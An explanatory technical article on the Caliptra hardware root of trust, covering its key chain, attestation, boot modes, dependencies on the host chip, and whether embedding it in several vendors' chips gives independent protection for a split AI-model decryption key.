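# Whether Caliptra inside vendors' own chips adds independent trust

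## What is Caliptra, and what would independent trust mean?

Caliptra is an open-source security block that chipmakers build into datacenter processors. It gives each chip a cryptographic identity and keeps a signed record of the firmware the chip started with, so that others can check it remotely. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched the project in October 2022.

The host chip is the processor that contains Caliptra, such as a central processor (CPU), a graphics processor (GPU), an AI accelerator or a storage drive's controller. Its circuits lie on a die, a small rectangle of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Caliptra takes up only about a quarter of a square millimetre of the die, according to the Caliptra 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Engineers describe circuits like this in source code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which sets out how data moves through the circuit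 on each tick of the clock. Software tools turn that code into a physical layout. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip beneath any operating system. A chipmaker can replace most firmware after the sale, but not the circuits or the first piece of boot code, which is stored in read-only memory (ROM).

A root of trust is the component that the rest of a security design relies on to behave correctly. It can be a separate chip on the circuit board (a discrete root) or, like Caliptra, a block inside a larger chip (an embedded root). *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bug at this level undermines every layer above it, and that a bug in the ROM or the RTL stays in every device already made.

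The root's main product is attestation, a signed statement of which chip this is and which firmware it booted. The Hot Chips slides compare Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room, whatever the room looks like inside. An attestation can be accurate even if the firmware it identifies has a security flaw.

Caliptra is a root of trust, though it is easy to confuse with a trusted execution environment, or TEE. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that keeps data secret even from the machine's operating system and administrators. Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own. The TEE protects a secret while a program uses it, and the root of trust supplies evidence that the chip around the TEE is genuine and started in a known state. Someone who wants to send a secret to a distant machine needs both that protection and that evidence.

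### Why one design, and who controls it

Server chips had roots of trust before 2022, but most were proprietary. The Open Compute Project, the industry group through which the four companies announced Caliptra, said that security properties were inconsistent from chip to chip and that the industry had worked around this by adding more roots of trust on the motherboard.

Russinovich explained in Microsoft's launch post, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, that someone with physical access can attack the wires between a processor and a discrete security chip on the motherboard, either to falsify the measurements sent over them or to steal the secrets the chip guards. (A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or settings, recorded before they take effect.) Moving the root of trust onto the processor's own die removes the exposed wires, but it also puts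 the root on the same silicon as the processor it reports on.

The cloud companies also had a more mundane motive. They buy chips from many suppliers, and they have to integrate each private root of trust and explain it to customers. The Hot Chips slides call this variety a massive drain on operations. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, drawing on conversations with engineers at the 2022 launch, reported that Microsoft and Google would require a root of trust based on Caliptra in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips supplied to their datacenters. This report is second-hand but consistent with the slides, and it suggests that buyers wanted uniformity at least as much as sellers did.

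There is also a security argument for uniformity. The Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) makes it most directly, arguing that with one consistent design, everyone's hardening effort goes into that design. Each release goes through a peer-reviewed validation plan, outside firms formally verify the design, and the project publishes the test results with the code. A single chipmaker's private root of trust is unlikely to get that much outside attention. The argument works only if vendors ship the same design, so CHIPS Alliance's specification states that the reference code, both RTL and firmware, "is intended to be adopted as-is, without modification".

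The Open Compute Project now publishes the major versions of the Caliptra specification, while the code belongs to a project of CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open hardware. The project took on the RTL, firmware and test suite, as announced in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone may contribute code, attend the meetings or build Caliptra into a chip. But according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a slide deck from about mid-2025, a technical committee made up of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and also settles the project's governance and trademark licensing. If each company has one vote, any three can carry a decision.

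The board of CHIPS Alliance, which is separate from that committee, sets policy for all the alliance's projects. The alliance's *Governance* page lists a Google employee as the board's chair, with members from Microsoft, AMD, Qualcomm and several smaller firms and universities. The alliance has run without a general manager in 2026. Its *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* mentions a possible certification programme for Caliptra, which is still being explored.

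More companies now have a stake in the single Caliptra design than when it was announced. Larabel (2022), in *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*, noted Intel's absence on the day of the announcement. By August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed speakers from Intel and Marvell alongside speakers from the four founders for Caliptra-related sessions at that autumn's Open Compute summit. Version 2.2 was also on the programme.

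### A key in several pieces

Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to run it in somebody else's datacenter. The company stores the model encrypted, but anyone who gets the decryption key gets the model. It doesn't want the key's security to depend on any one vendor's chip, so it splits the key into shares and gives each share to a chip from a different vendor.

The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. It splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them (the threshold) can recover it, but fewer than t reveal nothing. Suppose n = 3 and t = 2. The company treats the key as a number s, picks a random number a, and forms the line f(x) = s + ax. The three chips receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Two points determine a line, so any two chips can work out s. For example, the first two compute 2f(1) − f(2). A single point is consistent with every possible value of s, so a thief with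 one share learns nothing about the key. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, because otherwise a single share would leak a little information about s. For a higher threshold, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1.

Caliptra is used when a key share is handed over. Before the company releases a share, it asks the receiving chip for an attestation and checks it. After that, the TEE protects the share. An attacker who can forge one vendor's attestations can collect that vendor's share without attacking the TEE. Using the key is a further problem, because ordinary decryption recombines the shares on one machine.

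Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has built something close to this for a different secret, the keys with which users recover their accounts. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, which splits each key across three kinds of TEE on three clouds: Intel's SGX at Microsoft, AMD's SEV-SNP at Google, and Amazon's Nitro at Amazon. An attacker has to break all three, but recovery also needs all three to be working. At publication, Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

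All of this depends on an assumption about how chips fail. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find and exploit holes in all three before anyone notices the first hole and replaces the affected machines. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more recent design in which the set of chips changes over time, assumes outright that breaking different TEE hardware "requires distinct exploits". Past attacks give these assumptions some support. Researchers have broken Intel's SGX largely through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, while several of the attacks on AMD's SEV exploited its memory encryption. But separate companies designed those chips separately, so the attacks provide little evidence about chips that share a component.

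### What counts as failing separately

A failure domain is a set of components that one fault or attack can take down together. Which chips share a failure domain depends on the attack. Two chips share one if an attacker who succeeds against the first needs little further work to succeed against the second. How much work counts as "little" is a matter of judgement. A flaw in shared code may take months to find but only minutes to exploit again, so it would be odd to count the second use as a separate attack.

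The key in the example survives an attack if each failure domain for that attack holds fewer than t shares. When the threshold t is two, each domain can hold at most one share.

If the three chips are in one building, they are still three domains against someone who has found a hole in a single vendor's TEE, and the key is safe. But they are one domain against a technician who can open every rack and has the skill to attack each chip, so using three vendors makes much less difference than it seemed to. This is why Signal spread its shares over three cloud companies as well as three kinds of hardware. Even so, Signal writes the software that runs in all three places, so the three could be a single domain to a dishonest insider at Signal. Connell and colleagues address that threat by letting users' apps audit the server code and by preventing one version of the server from handing its data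 to the next.

We therefore can't say whether Caliptra is a separate failure domain without specifying an attacker. Five attackers are enough to cover the relevant cases.

- Hostile software on the host chip. The attacker has taken over the operating system, or firmware elsewhere on the chip, and can send Caliptra whatever commands that position allows. CHIPS Alliance's threat model goes further for the most valuable secrets and gives this attacker all the replaceable code on the chip, Caliptra's own included.

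- A physical attacker. This person has the machine on a bench, or at least within reach, and can disturb the chip's voltage or clock to make it skip a check, or read secrets out of its power consumption. The specification counts such attacks as in scope but only recommends countermeasures, if strongly. It leaves out attacks that open the package and probe the silicon.

- The chipmaker. It may be malicious, or a government may coerce it, or a thief may have got into its systems and taken the keys with which it signs firmware. The three cases differ morally and legally. For the share they can come to the same thing.

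- The machine's owner, usually a cloud company. The owner has the physical access of the bench attacker and administrative control of the software, with more time than either of the outsiders and no need to hide. It also has a formal say, alongside the vendor, in which firmware updates the chip accepts.

- Someone who finds a flaw in the shared design. This attacker needs no position inside any company, since the source code is public; MacDonald and colleagues recently used AI agents to find 64 security-relevant bugs, all previously unknown and since confirmed by maintainers, in Caliptra and two related open-source projects.

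These can overlap. A cloud company that designs its own processors, as Google and Microsoft do, is both owner and chipmaker. An outsider who knows of a flaw in the shared design may still need hostile software on each host to exploit it.

### Two questions that sound like one

People who call Caliptra "independent" may mean that it is independent of its host chip, so that it still reports accurately and protects its secrets when an attacker compromises the rest of the chip. They may instead mean that the Caliptra in one vendor's chip is independent of the Caliptra in another's, so that an attacker who defeats the first still has to start over on the second.

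Neither kind of independence implies the other. Caliptra could be completely isolated from its host and still have an undiscovered ROM bug that makes it fail on every vendor's chip at once. Conversely, a Caliptra that is compromised whenever its host is compromised adds nothing on its own chip. But if the hosts are different enough, they fall to different attacks at different times, and the split key is about as secure as it would have been without Caliptra. Whether one attack can reach two shares of the key depends on the second kind of independence, between chips, while the first kind, between Caliptra and its host, affects how hard any one share is to get.

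In passive mode, the host chip's own security engine still runs the boot process, and Caliptra works beside it. CHIPS Alliance's specification describes their trust levels as "not hierarchical", with each component responsible for different things. Caliptra is an added safeguard in this mode, but it helps only if an attacker must defeat both components rather than just the easier one.

In subsystem mode, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra and its companion hardware take over the security engine's functions. Caliptra may then replace a root of trust that the vendor designed itself, so the fair comparison is with that earlier root. The old root may well have been worse, with less testing, no outside review and a small team behind it, but it was the vendor's own. Replacing a weak private root with Caliptra can make a chip harder to break but also give it a weakness in common with competitors'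 chips.

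## How does Caliptra identify a chip and report what it booted?

Caliptra identifies a chip with a chain of cryptographic keys, which it recomputes each time the chip powers on. The first key depends only on a secret inside the chip. Later keys also depend on the firmware that Caliptra itself runs, and Caliptra uses the last one to sign a record of what the rest of the chip loaded.

Caliptra is a small computer inside the host chip. It has its own RISC-V processor core, ROM and memory, and engines for hashing, encryption and signatures. Bryankel puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, with about 62% of them in the cryptographic engines, the key vault and the logic that moves keys between them.

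The key vault is a set of numbered slots for secrets. Caliptra's firmware can have an engine sign something with the key in slot 7, but it can't read the key. The rest of the host chip communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a shared buffer where a component writes a command and later reads the response. Startup takes less than 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz, according to CHIPS Alliance, and after that the core is mostly idle until the next command.

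Version 2.1 keeps the identity chain and boot process of version 2.0. The new RTL, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025, mostly supports other functions. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists additions including ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to withstand quantum computers, and L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting storage drives. The mailbox also shrinks from 256 KiB to 16 KiB when Caliptra runs in subsystem mode. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* also lists a new engine for the SHA-3 family of hash functions.

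### From a secret in fuses to a signing key

Caliptra derives its keys using DICE, a method from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Under the group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), the hardware combines a secret unique to the chip with a hash of the first replaceable code. The result, called a compound device identifier (CDI), is also secret, and the hardware passes it only to the code that was hashed. Under Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each program can repeat this step for the next one it loads, using its own CDI in place of the chip's original secret.

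The mixing function is HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key and some data. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated output, and nobody can recover the key from the output.

Caliptra's original secret is the Unique Device Secret (UDS). Fuses, which are one-time switches on the die, hold it as a scrambled 512-bit seed. The ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance describes a cold boot, which starts with the power off. Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed with a key that only the hardware has and puts the result in slot 0 of the key vault. The ROM clears the seed and the key from their registers, computes the first CDI, and erases slot 0. No later firmware can use the UDS until the next cold boot, when the ROM repeats these steps.

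Slightly simplified, the chain of CDIs is:

- C₁ = HMAC(UDS, a fixed label)
- C₂ = HMAC(C₁, E)
- C₃ = HMAC(C₂, S ‖ H(FMC))
- C₄ = HMAC(C₃, H(Runtime))

E is "field entropy", random bits that the chip's owner can burn into more fuses after delivery. S is the chip's security state, which includes whether its debugging port is open. FMC is the first mutable code, a small program that loads the larger Runtime firmware. H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

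Caliptra uses each CDI as the seed for two key pairs, one for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and one for ML-DSA, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The private keys stay in the vault, and each public key goes into a certificate, a signed statement of what the key belongs to.

| Key | What goes in at this step | Who signs its certificate | When the key changes |
|---|---|---|---|
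| IDevID (initial device identity) | The UDS | The vendor's certificate authority, at manufacture | Never |
| LDevID (local device identity) | The owner's field entropy | IDevID key | When the owner burns in new entropy |
| FMC alias key | Hash of the FMC, security state, owner's firmware-signing key | LDevID key | When any of these changes |
| Runtime alias key | Hash of the Runtime | FMC alias key | When the Runtime changes |
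| Leaf key | Recorded measurements, including the Runtime's update history | Runtime alias key | When those measurements change |

A change at any step also changes every key below it in the table.

The IDevID key identifies the physical chip. In the factory, Caliptra's ROM generates the key and a certificate request, and the vendor signs the certificate. Nobody can replace this key later, even if a thief copies the UDS before the chip reaches its owner and uses it to compute the key. If the owner adds field entropy, a thief who has only the UDS can't compute the LDevID key. This step is optional, and without it the LDevID key is no safer than the IDevID key. After the ROM signs the LDevID certificate, it erases the IDevID private key from the vault so that later firmware can't sign with it.

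The FMC alias key is the first key in the chain that depends on firmware. If an attacker gets Caliptra to load an altered Runtime, perhaps with a stolen signing key, the FMC hashes the altered code before starting it, which changes C₄ and therefore the Runtime alias key. The new key's certificate contains the altered code's hash, which a verifier won't find on its list of approved versions. The altered Runtime can't compute the genuine version's key because that requires C₃, which the FMC doesn't pass to it. These protections cover only the code as loaded, so if an attacker exploits a bug in the genuine Runtime while it is running, the keys and certificates stay the same.

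If stored data were encrypted under a key that changes with the firmware, an update would make it unreadable. The ROM therefore also derives a "key ladder" from C₂, with one key for each firmware security version number, which vendors raise when they fix a serious flaw. A one-way function turns the key for version 5 into the key for version 4, and so on down. Firmware at version 5 can read data from version 4, but someone who reloads the flawed version 4 can't read data that version 5 encrypted under its own key.

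### Two ways to boot

In passive mode, Caliptra's ROM and the host chip's own ROM both start at power-on. Caliptra's ROM derives the first keys and signals that it is ready for firmware. The host's ROM then fetches the first piece of replaceable firmware.

If that piece is Caliptra's own firmware, the host's ROM passes it through the mailbox. Caliptra's ROM checks the vendor's and owner's signatures on it, and normally also checks that the firmware's security version isn't older than the minimum in the fuses. It then measures the firmware and starts it. If the first piece is the host's firmware, the host's ROM hashes it and deposits the hash in Caliptra with a "stash measurement" command before running it. After that, each stage of host firmware fetches the next one, checks it, deposits its hash and hands over control.

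Caliptra's ROM accepts at most eight of these deposits before its Runtime takes over. A ninth causes a fatal error, and CHIPS Alliance requires the chip to turn attestation off until the next cold reset. Without that rule, the host could load a ninth piece of firmware and still present an eight-entry record that looked complete.

In passive mode, Caliptra receives hashes of the host's firmware but not the firmware itself. If the host submits the hash of an approved version and runs something else, Caliptra will sign a record that contains the approved hash. A draft of the 2.1 specification from CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its threat table as "SoC sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra" (the SoC, or system-on-chip, is the host), with the mitigations column left blank.

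In subsystem mode, Caliptra does the hashing itself. The vendor's firmware runs on a companion microcontroller, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which does no cryptography, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024). The MCU's ROM does basic setup and releases Caliptra from reset. Another component on the circuit board, typically the controller that manages the server, then sends in the firmware one image at a time.

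Caliptra's ROM first checks, measures and starts Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra then receives a manifest, which is a signed list of the hashes of approved firmware for the rest of the chip, followed by the MCU's firmware. It writes the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU can't yet access, hashes it there, and looks for the hash in the manifest. If it finds a match, it sets a "go" bit, and the MCU's ROM jumps to the new code. The MCU then fetches the chip's remaining firmware and submits each image to Caliptra for approval.

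The evidence is strongest for the MCU's own firmware, because Caliptra hashes the copy that will run. For later images, the MCU may send the data to Caliptra's hashing engine while writing it straight to its destination. Caliptra then relies on the MCU to run the same firmware that was hashed, though it has already checked the MCU's own firmware. The vendor must also design the chip so that no image can run before its go signal, and CHIPS Alliance offers only recommendations for the circuits outside the subsystem. The MCU's ROM must still deposit measurements of any sensitive code or settings that it loads before Caliptra's firmware starts, within the same limit of eight.

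### Recording updates as well as the current version

Caliptra has 32 measurement registers of 384 bits each. Some hold a current measurement, which describes the firmware running now. Others are cumulative and cover everything since the last cold boot. Firmware can't overwrite a cumulative register. It can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

The cumulative registers matter because Caliptra can update its firmware without restarting the machine, which CHIPS Alliance calls a hitless update. Suppose the Runtime has three versions, A, B and C, and B has a serious flaw. One chip boots A, updates to B and then to C. Another updates straight from A to C. Both now run C, so their current measurements are identical, but their cumulative registers differ. If a, b and c are the measurements of the three versions, and the cumulative register starts at zero, it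 ends up as H(H(H(0‖a)‖b)‖c) on the first chip and H(H(0‖a)‖c) on the second.

A verifier can't recover the history from the hash, so the chip also supplies a log of updates. The log needs no protection because the verifier repeats the calculation with its entries and compares the result with the register. To hide version B, an attacker would have to find a different list of measurements that gives the same final hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

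Before each new Runtime starts, the FMC extends the register that tracks the Runtime. A hitless update can't change the FMC, because Caliptra's ROM stops the boot if the FMC's hash differs from the one at cold boot. So even a malicious version B can't replace the code that recorded it in the register. It could, however, alter the host's measurements, some of which the Runtime keeps in ordinary memory across updates.

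Caliptra also tracks updates to other components of the host chip. It counts each component's resets and updates and extends a cumulative measurement each time. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a component boots firmware A, resets once, updates to B and then resets twice, so the verifier should compute the chain A, A, B, B, B. Caliptra relies on the host to send it a command when a component changes.

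### Checking an attestation link by link

Suppose the company wants to release one share of its model key to a chip whose Caliptra is in passive mode and running version C of the Runtime. The company knows that version B is bad. It sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Software on the host passes the nonce to Caliptra for signing and returns the signature, the certificates and the update log. The company then makes six checks.

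1. It checks the vendor's signature on the IDevID certificate, and the IDevID key's signature on the LDevID certificate. The vendor's signature is a promise that the IDevID key belongs to a real Caliptra in one of its chips, so this link rests on the vendor. If the owner has certified either key itself, the company can rely on the owner instead.

2. It reads the FMC alias certificate, which the LDevID key signed. The FMC's hash must be on the approved list, and that hash rests on Caliptra, whose ROM computed it. The certificate also shows whether debugging is locked, but Caliptra gets that setting from signals that the host supplies. A third entry identifies the owner's firmware-signing key. Unless the fuses specify an owner key, Caliptra accepts whichever one arrives with the firmware, so the company should check that it is the right one.

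3. It reads the Runtime alias certificate, which the FMC alias key signed, and finds the hash of version C. The FMC computed this hash. The company has just confirmed that the FMC is an approved version, so this link rests on Caliptra too.

4. It turns to the leaf certificate, which the Runtime alias key signed and which contains the cumulative register for the Runtime. The company replays the log against the register and confirms that version B hasn't run since the last cold boot. This also rests on Caliptra.

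5. It compares the host firmware's hashes, which are in the same leaf certificate, with approved values. Because version B never ran, the company can assume that Caliptra has kept these hashes as it received them. Whether they were true when they arrived rests on the host.

6. It checks the leaf key's signature on the nonce. Caliptra's Runtime allows the use of a leaf key only while the measurements in its certificate match the current state. A signature on a new nonce therefore shows that the measurements are up to date and that nobody is replaying an old attestation. This link rests on Caliptra.

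Only the fifth of the six checks covers the firmware on the rest of the chip, and the other five concern Caliptra itself. The TEE will hold the share on the rest of the chip, so the fifth check may matter most to the company.

The host's measurements are still useful in passive mode. Each stage of host firmware records the next stage's hash in Caliptra before handing over control. By the time an attacker exploits a bug in the third stage, the first three hashes are already recorded, so the attacker can falsify only the later ones unless they also break Caliptra. If the company knows about the bug, it will recognise the vulnerable version in the record and withhold the share. If the bug is still secret, or the attacker controls the host's ROM, the company gets no such warning and all six checks can succeed on a compromised chip. In subsystem mode, the attacker would also have to get past the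 hashes that Caliptra computes itself.

After a sound attestation, the company still needs an encrypted channel to the chip. One of Caliptra's intended uses is to sign messages for SPDM, a protocol devices use to authenticate each other and set up encrypted sessions. In subsystem mode, the chip's end of the protocol runs on the MCU, whose firmware Caliptra has hashed and approved. In passive mode, it runs on the host's own processor, and the company's only evidence about that software is a hash that the host reported.

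## What does Caliptra depend on from the chip around it?

Besides the firmware hashes that the host reports, Caliptra depends on the chip around it for its clock, for the memory that holds its boot code, which the chipmaker connects, and for its secrets, which come from fuses elsewhere on the die. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* is a guide for integrators, the engineers who build Caliptra into a chip. It lists every signal that passes between Caliptra and the rest of the chip and explains what integrators must do before Caliptra can rely on those signals.

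A bad input may stop Caliptra, lead it to sign a false statement, or expose its keys. If Caliptra stops on one chip, that chip produces no attestation. The company with the split model key then loses the use of one share but can still recover the key with the other two. If Caliptra signs a false statement, the company may hand a share to a compromised chip. An attacker who has Caliptra's keys can imitate the chip from any computer until the company stops accepting that chip's certificates.

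### What crosses the boundary

The table draws on the integration specification and on the threat model and fuse rules in CHIPS Alliance's main specification. Every row except the last describes passive mode.

| What the host supplies | What goes wrong if it is faulty or hostile | What Caliptra does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Caliptra stops, or a disturbed clock makes it skip a check | Repeats critical decisions in its code, but has no clock of its own |
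| Power-good (a signal that the power supply is stable) and reset | Caliptra stays off, or restarts alone and accepts a new set of false measurements | Clears its state on a cold reset, but has no input that shows whether the host restarted too |
| Memory for the ROM, firmware and working data | Caliptra crashes, or runs altered code that can sign with its keys | Corrects or detects small errors in most working memory, and encrypts keys that its firmware stores there |
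| Raw noise for random numbers | Startup stalls, or the random numbers become predictable | Runs statistical tests and discards samples that fail |
| Fuse contents | Caliptra can't start, accepts the wrong firmware, or loses its identity secret to a thief | Locks the values until the next cold reset and certifies a hash of the key settings |
| Security-state wires (whether debugging is open) | Caliptra certifies that debugging is locked when it isn't | Wipes its secrets if the wires signal debugging |
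| Scan-mode signal (factory testing is about to start) | Test equipment reads keys out of Caliptra's circuits | Wipes its secrets if the signal arrives |
| Labels on bus requests | One component sends commands or measurements under another's label | Ignores requests without an approved label |
| Measurements of host firmware | Caliptra signs a record containing false hashes | Protects the hashes after they arrive, but can't check them |
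| Address straps (subsystem mode only) | Caliptra reads from or writes to the wrong place | Locks the addresses once the fuse values have loaded |

### Inputs that can stop Caliptra

The surrounding chip can easily stop Caliptra. The host has to run the clock for at least ten cycles before raising power-good and wait at least ten more before releasing reset. It then loads the fuse values and sets a "fuse done" bit. Without that bit, Caliptra's processor never starts. Once Caliptra is running, any component with access to the mailbox can lock it for a command and never release the lock. Caliptra's firmware can force the lock open, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't require it to.

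A badly timed warm reset, which restarts Caliptra's logic while the power stays on, can have the same effect. According to CHIPS Alliance, a reset while the ROM or FMC is running may disable Caliptra until the next cold reset. If it interrupts the Runtime during a command, Caliptra keeps working but may no longer use its production keys.

These failures are safe as long as somebody notices them. After a fatal error, Caliptra clears its key vault and raises a signal meant to halt the host's boot if a measurement hasn't gone through. A host that has already booted doesn't have to react immediately. The company's share is therefore safe only if the company treats a missing attestation as a failed attestation.

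### Inputs that can make Caliptra sign something false

If a vendor's design lets the power-good signal drop for Caliptra alone, an attacker could use the signal to falsify Caliptra's record of the boot, as well as to stop Caliptra. When the signal drops, Caliptra goes through a cold reset and loses its measurements, while compromised firmware on the host keeps running. If the chip's fuse logic then reloads Caliptra's secrets, the compromised firmware can submit the hashes of clean firmware, and Caliptra will sign them as the record of the boot.

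This is presumably why CHIPS Alliance requires integrators to tie Caliptra's power-good signal to the host's and forbids cutting Caliptra's power separately. Its only stated reason is that the threat model requires both rules. It also allows recovery from a fatal error only through a power-good reset of the host, whereas the main specification lets the host perform a warm reset of Caliptra alone. A warm reset is less of a problem here because it leaves Caliptra's memory intact.

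Three wires carry the security state. One shows whether debugging is locked, and the other two show whether the chip is unprovisioned, in manufacturing or in production. If the host's debugging port is open while the wires signal "locked, in production", the FMC alias certificate is false, and someone with a debugger may be able to read the company's share out of the host. CHIPS Alliance requires a hardware state machine to drive the host's security state, which should keep firmware from changing it.

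The main specification is inconsistent about this input. It first states that the root of trust must control the security states, but later states that the host's state determines Caliptra's. The wiring matches the later statement. Four of the eight combinations of the three wires have no assigned meaning. The definitions class them as insecure, which would require a wipe, but a note under the table of states treats them as secure.

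Caliptra's ROM and working memory also lie outside the block, because memory circuits differ from one manufacturing process to another. Caliptra sends out an address, and the vendor's memory returns the next instruction. No step in deriving the chain of keys uses a hash of the ROM. A chip with altered ROM code could therefore derive the genuine keys and sign anything with them, even though no code can read the keys out of the vault.

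Most of the working memory stores seven check bits with every 32 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This protects against faults, but a hostile memory could return different data with matching check bits. After a warm reset, the ROM skips loading the firmware because it is already in memory. If the memory changed during the reset, altered code could run with the genuine firmware's keys.

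Vendors may add their own error-handling logic around these memories. In CHIPS Alliance's example, engineers can use that logic to inject errors, and the security-state signal turns error injection off in production chips. A wrong security state could therefore also let someone corrupt Caliptra's memory.

A hostile fuse value can weaken Caliptra without making it sign anything false. In passive mode, the host copies the fuse values, including the hash of the vendor's firmware-signing keys, into Caliptra's registers after each cold reset. If the host substitutes a hash of an attacker's keys, Caliptra will accept firmware that the attacker has signed. But before that firmware runs, the ROM hashes the signing-key settings and the setting that disables protection against old firmware, and puts the result in the FMC alias certificate. A verifier who compares that hash with the expected value will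 see the change.

The last of these inputs is the label on each bus request. Host components reach Caliptra over a shared bus called AXI, and each request carries a label, AXI_USER, that identifies the sender. Caliptra accepts mailbox requests with one default label or up to five others, and drops the rest. Its Runtime also gives one label more privileges than the others. The host's circuits attach the labels, so if two components can send the same one, Caliptra can't tell them apart.

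CHIPS Alliance requires each component's label to be unique. It also strongly recommends that integrators fix the list of approved labels in the RTL, or have the host's ROM set it before any replaceable firmware runs. If a vendor lets replaceable firmware set the list, an attacker who controls that firmware can approve a component of their choice.

### Inputs that can expose Caliptra's keys

Caliptra wipes its secrets when debugging opens and when factory testing begins, but the protection is stronger for debugging. In passive mode, Caliptra's own debugging port opens only if the security-state wires signal debugging at a reset. The same signal makes Caliptra clear its key vault and replace the UDS with a publicly known value, so a hostile host can't use the wires to open the port without also triggering the wipe.

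Caliptra also relies on the host chip to warn it before factory testing. Engineers connect a chip's flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, into long "scan chains" so that test equipment can shift their contents out. CHIPS Alliance requires the host to raise the scan-mode signal for 5,000 clock cycles, or 12.5 microseconds at 400 MHz, before it turns on the chains, which gives Caliptra time to wipe its secrets. But a separate signal, also supplied by the integrator, turns on the chains. If a faulty or hostile host turns them on without first raising the scan-mode signal, keys may come out with the test data.

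The ROM will usually have erased the UDS by then, but the alias keys are still in the vault, and a stolen one stays useful until the firmware or settings change.

#### The noise source

Caliptra normally has its own random-number generator, but the generator needs raw noise from a physical source that the host supplies. The ROM relies mainly on two tests of that noise. The first counts the 1s in a window of 2,048 bits and by default accepts anything from about 25% to 75%. The second checks whether a noise line repeats the same bit too many times in a row, with a default limit of 41.

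CHIPS Alliance strongly advises vendors to measure the noise on their own silicon and replace these defaults. The limit on repeats should be

limit = −log₂(α) / H + 1

where α is the acceptable chance of rejecting good noise and H is the entropy, or unpredictability, per bit. With α = 2⁻⁴⁰ and H = 0.5, the limit is 81. The same assumptions give a range of 457 to 1,591 ones per window.

A source that alternates between 0 and 1 passes both tests, with either set of limits. It produces 1,024 ones in each window and never produces the same bit twice in a row, yet anyone can predict its output. The tests can catch a source that has broken in a common way, but not one that somebody has rigged.

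The damage from a predictable random number source depends on when Caliptra uses the numbers. During boot, the ROM uses them only for countermeasures against tampering, and the identity keys come from the fuses. A predictable source makes Caliptra easier to attack at this stage but doesn't directly reveal those keys. Later, the Runtime offers random numbers and key exchange to the rest of the chip, and an attacker who can predict the numbers might work out the keys for encrypted sessions. In subsystem mode, the factory can also use the generator to create the UDS seed, so a rigged source could endanger the chip's identity.

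Vendors using passive mode can instead have the host's random-number generator write its output into Caliptra's registers. Unless the host restricts those registers to one bus label, any component on the bus can write the numbers Caliptra treats as random. CHIPS Alliance discourages this arrangement for production chips and forbids it in subsystem mode.

#### Secrets that pass through the host

In passive mode, the host delivers the scrambled UDS seed to Caliptra and also supplies the key that unscrambles it. Anyone who obtains both can recompute the chip's identity keys. CHIPS Alliance therefore bars all replaceable code from reading the secret fuses. If a vendor wants the US government's FIPS 140-3 certification for its cryptography, a hardware state machine has to copy the secrets, so that not even the host's ROM handles them.

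The engine that makes ML-DSA signatures also keeps its working data in memory outside Caliptra. Intermediate values from signing pass through that memory, so a hostile vendor could in principle add circuits to collect them.

In subsystem mode, Caliptra can read and write elsewhere on the chip by itself. This creates another exposure, because the host supplies the addresses of the components Caliptra works with. It does so through straps, which are inputs that Caliptra samples as it leaves reset. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) includes a strap for the address to which Caliptra releases a storage drive's encryption key under L.O.C.K. If that address is wrong, Caliptra will write the key somewhere else on the chip.

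The strap wires set only the starting values of many of these addresses. Host firmware can overwrite them until the "fuse done" bit locks them, so any code that runs before then has to be trustworthy.

### What the specification leaves to the chipmaker

CHIPS Alliance explicitly excludes much of the work of putting Caliptra into silicon from its main specification:

- foundry blocks, the ready-made circuits for a particular factory's process, which typically include memories and fuse arrays;
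- physical countermeasures in the layout, such as metal shielding over sensitive circuits;
- analog parts, such as oscillators and noise sources;
- testing and initialisation after manufacture, which outside companies often carry out;
- certification.

Many of the inputs in the table come from this excluded work. The clock and the noise start in analog circuits, the memories and fuses are typically foundry blocks, and scan chains exist for testing after manufacture. The exclusion also weakens some of the listed defences. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists only "environmental monitoring and protection" as a mitigation for tampering with the security-state wires or the bus labels. That means sensors for abnormal voltage, clock speed or temperature, and even in subsystem mode these are optional circuitry that a vendor "may choose to add".

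The integration specification covers some of these dependencies in a table of requirements, each with a "definition of done". For 47 of the 71 entries, this is a "statement of conformance", in which the vendor declares that it has complied. Only five entries require a test on finished silicon, and all five concern fuses. For 16 entries on bus labels, the column contains only the word "Security", which doesn't describe a check.

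The wording also varies in strength. A vendor "shall" derive Caliptra's clock from an on-die oscillator, but only "should" defend against someone stopping or disturbing the clock from outside.

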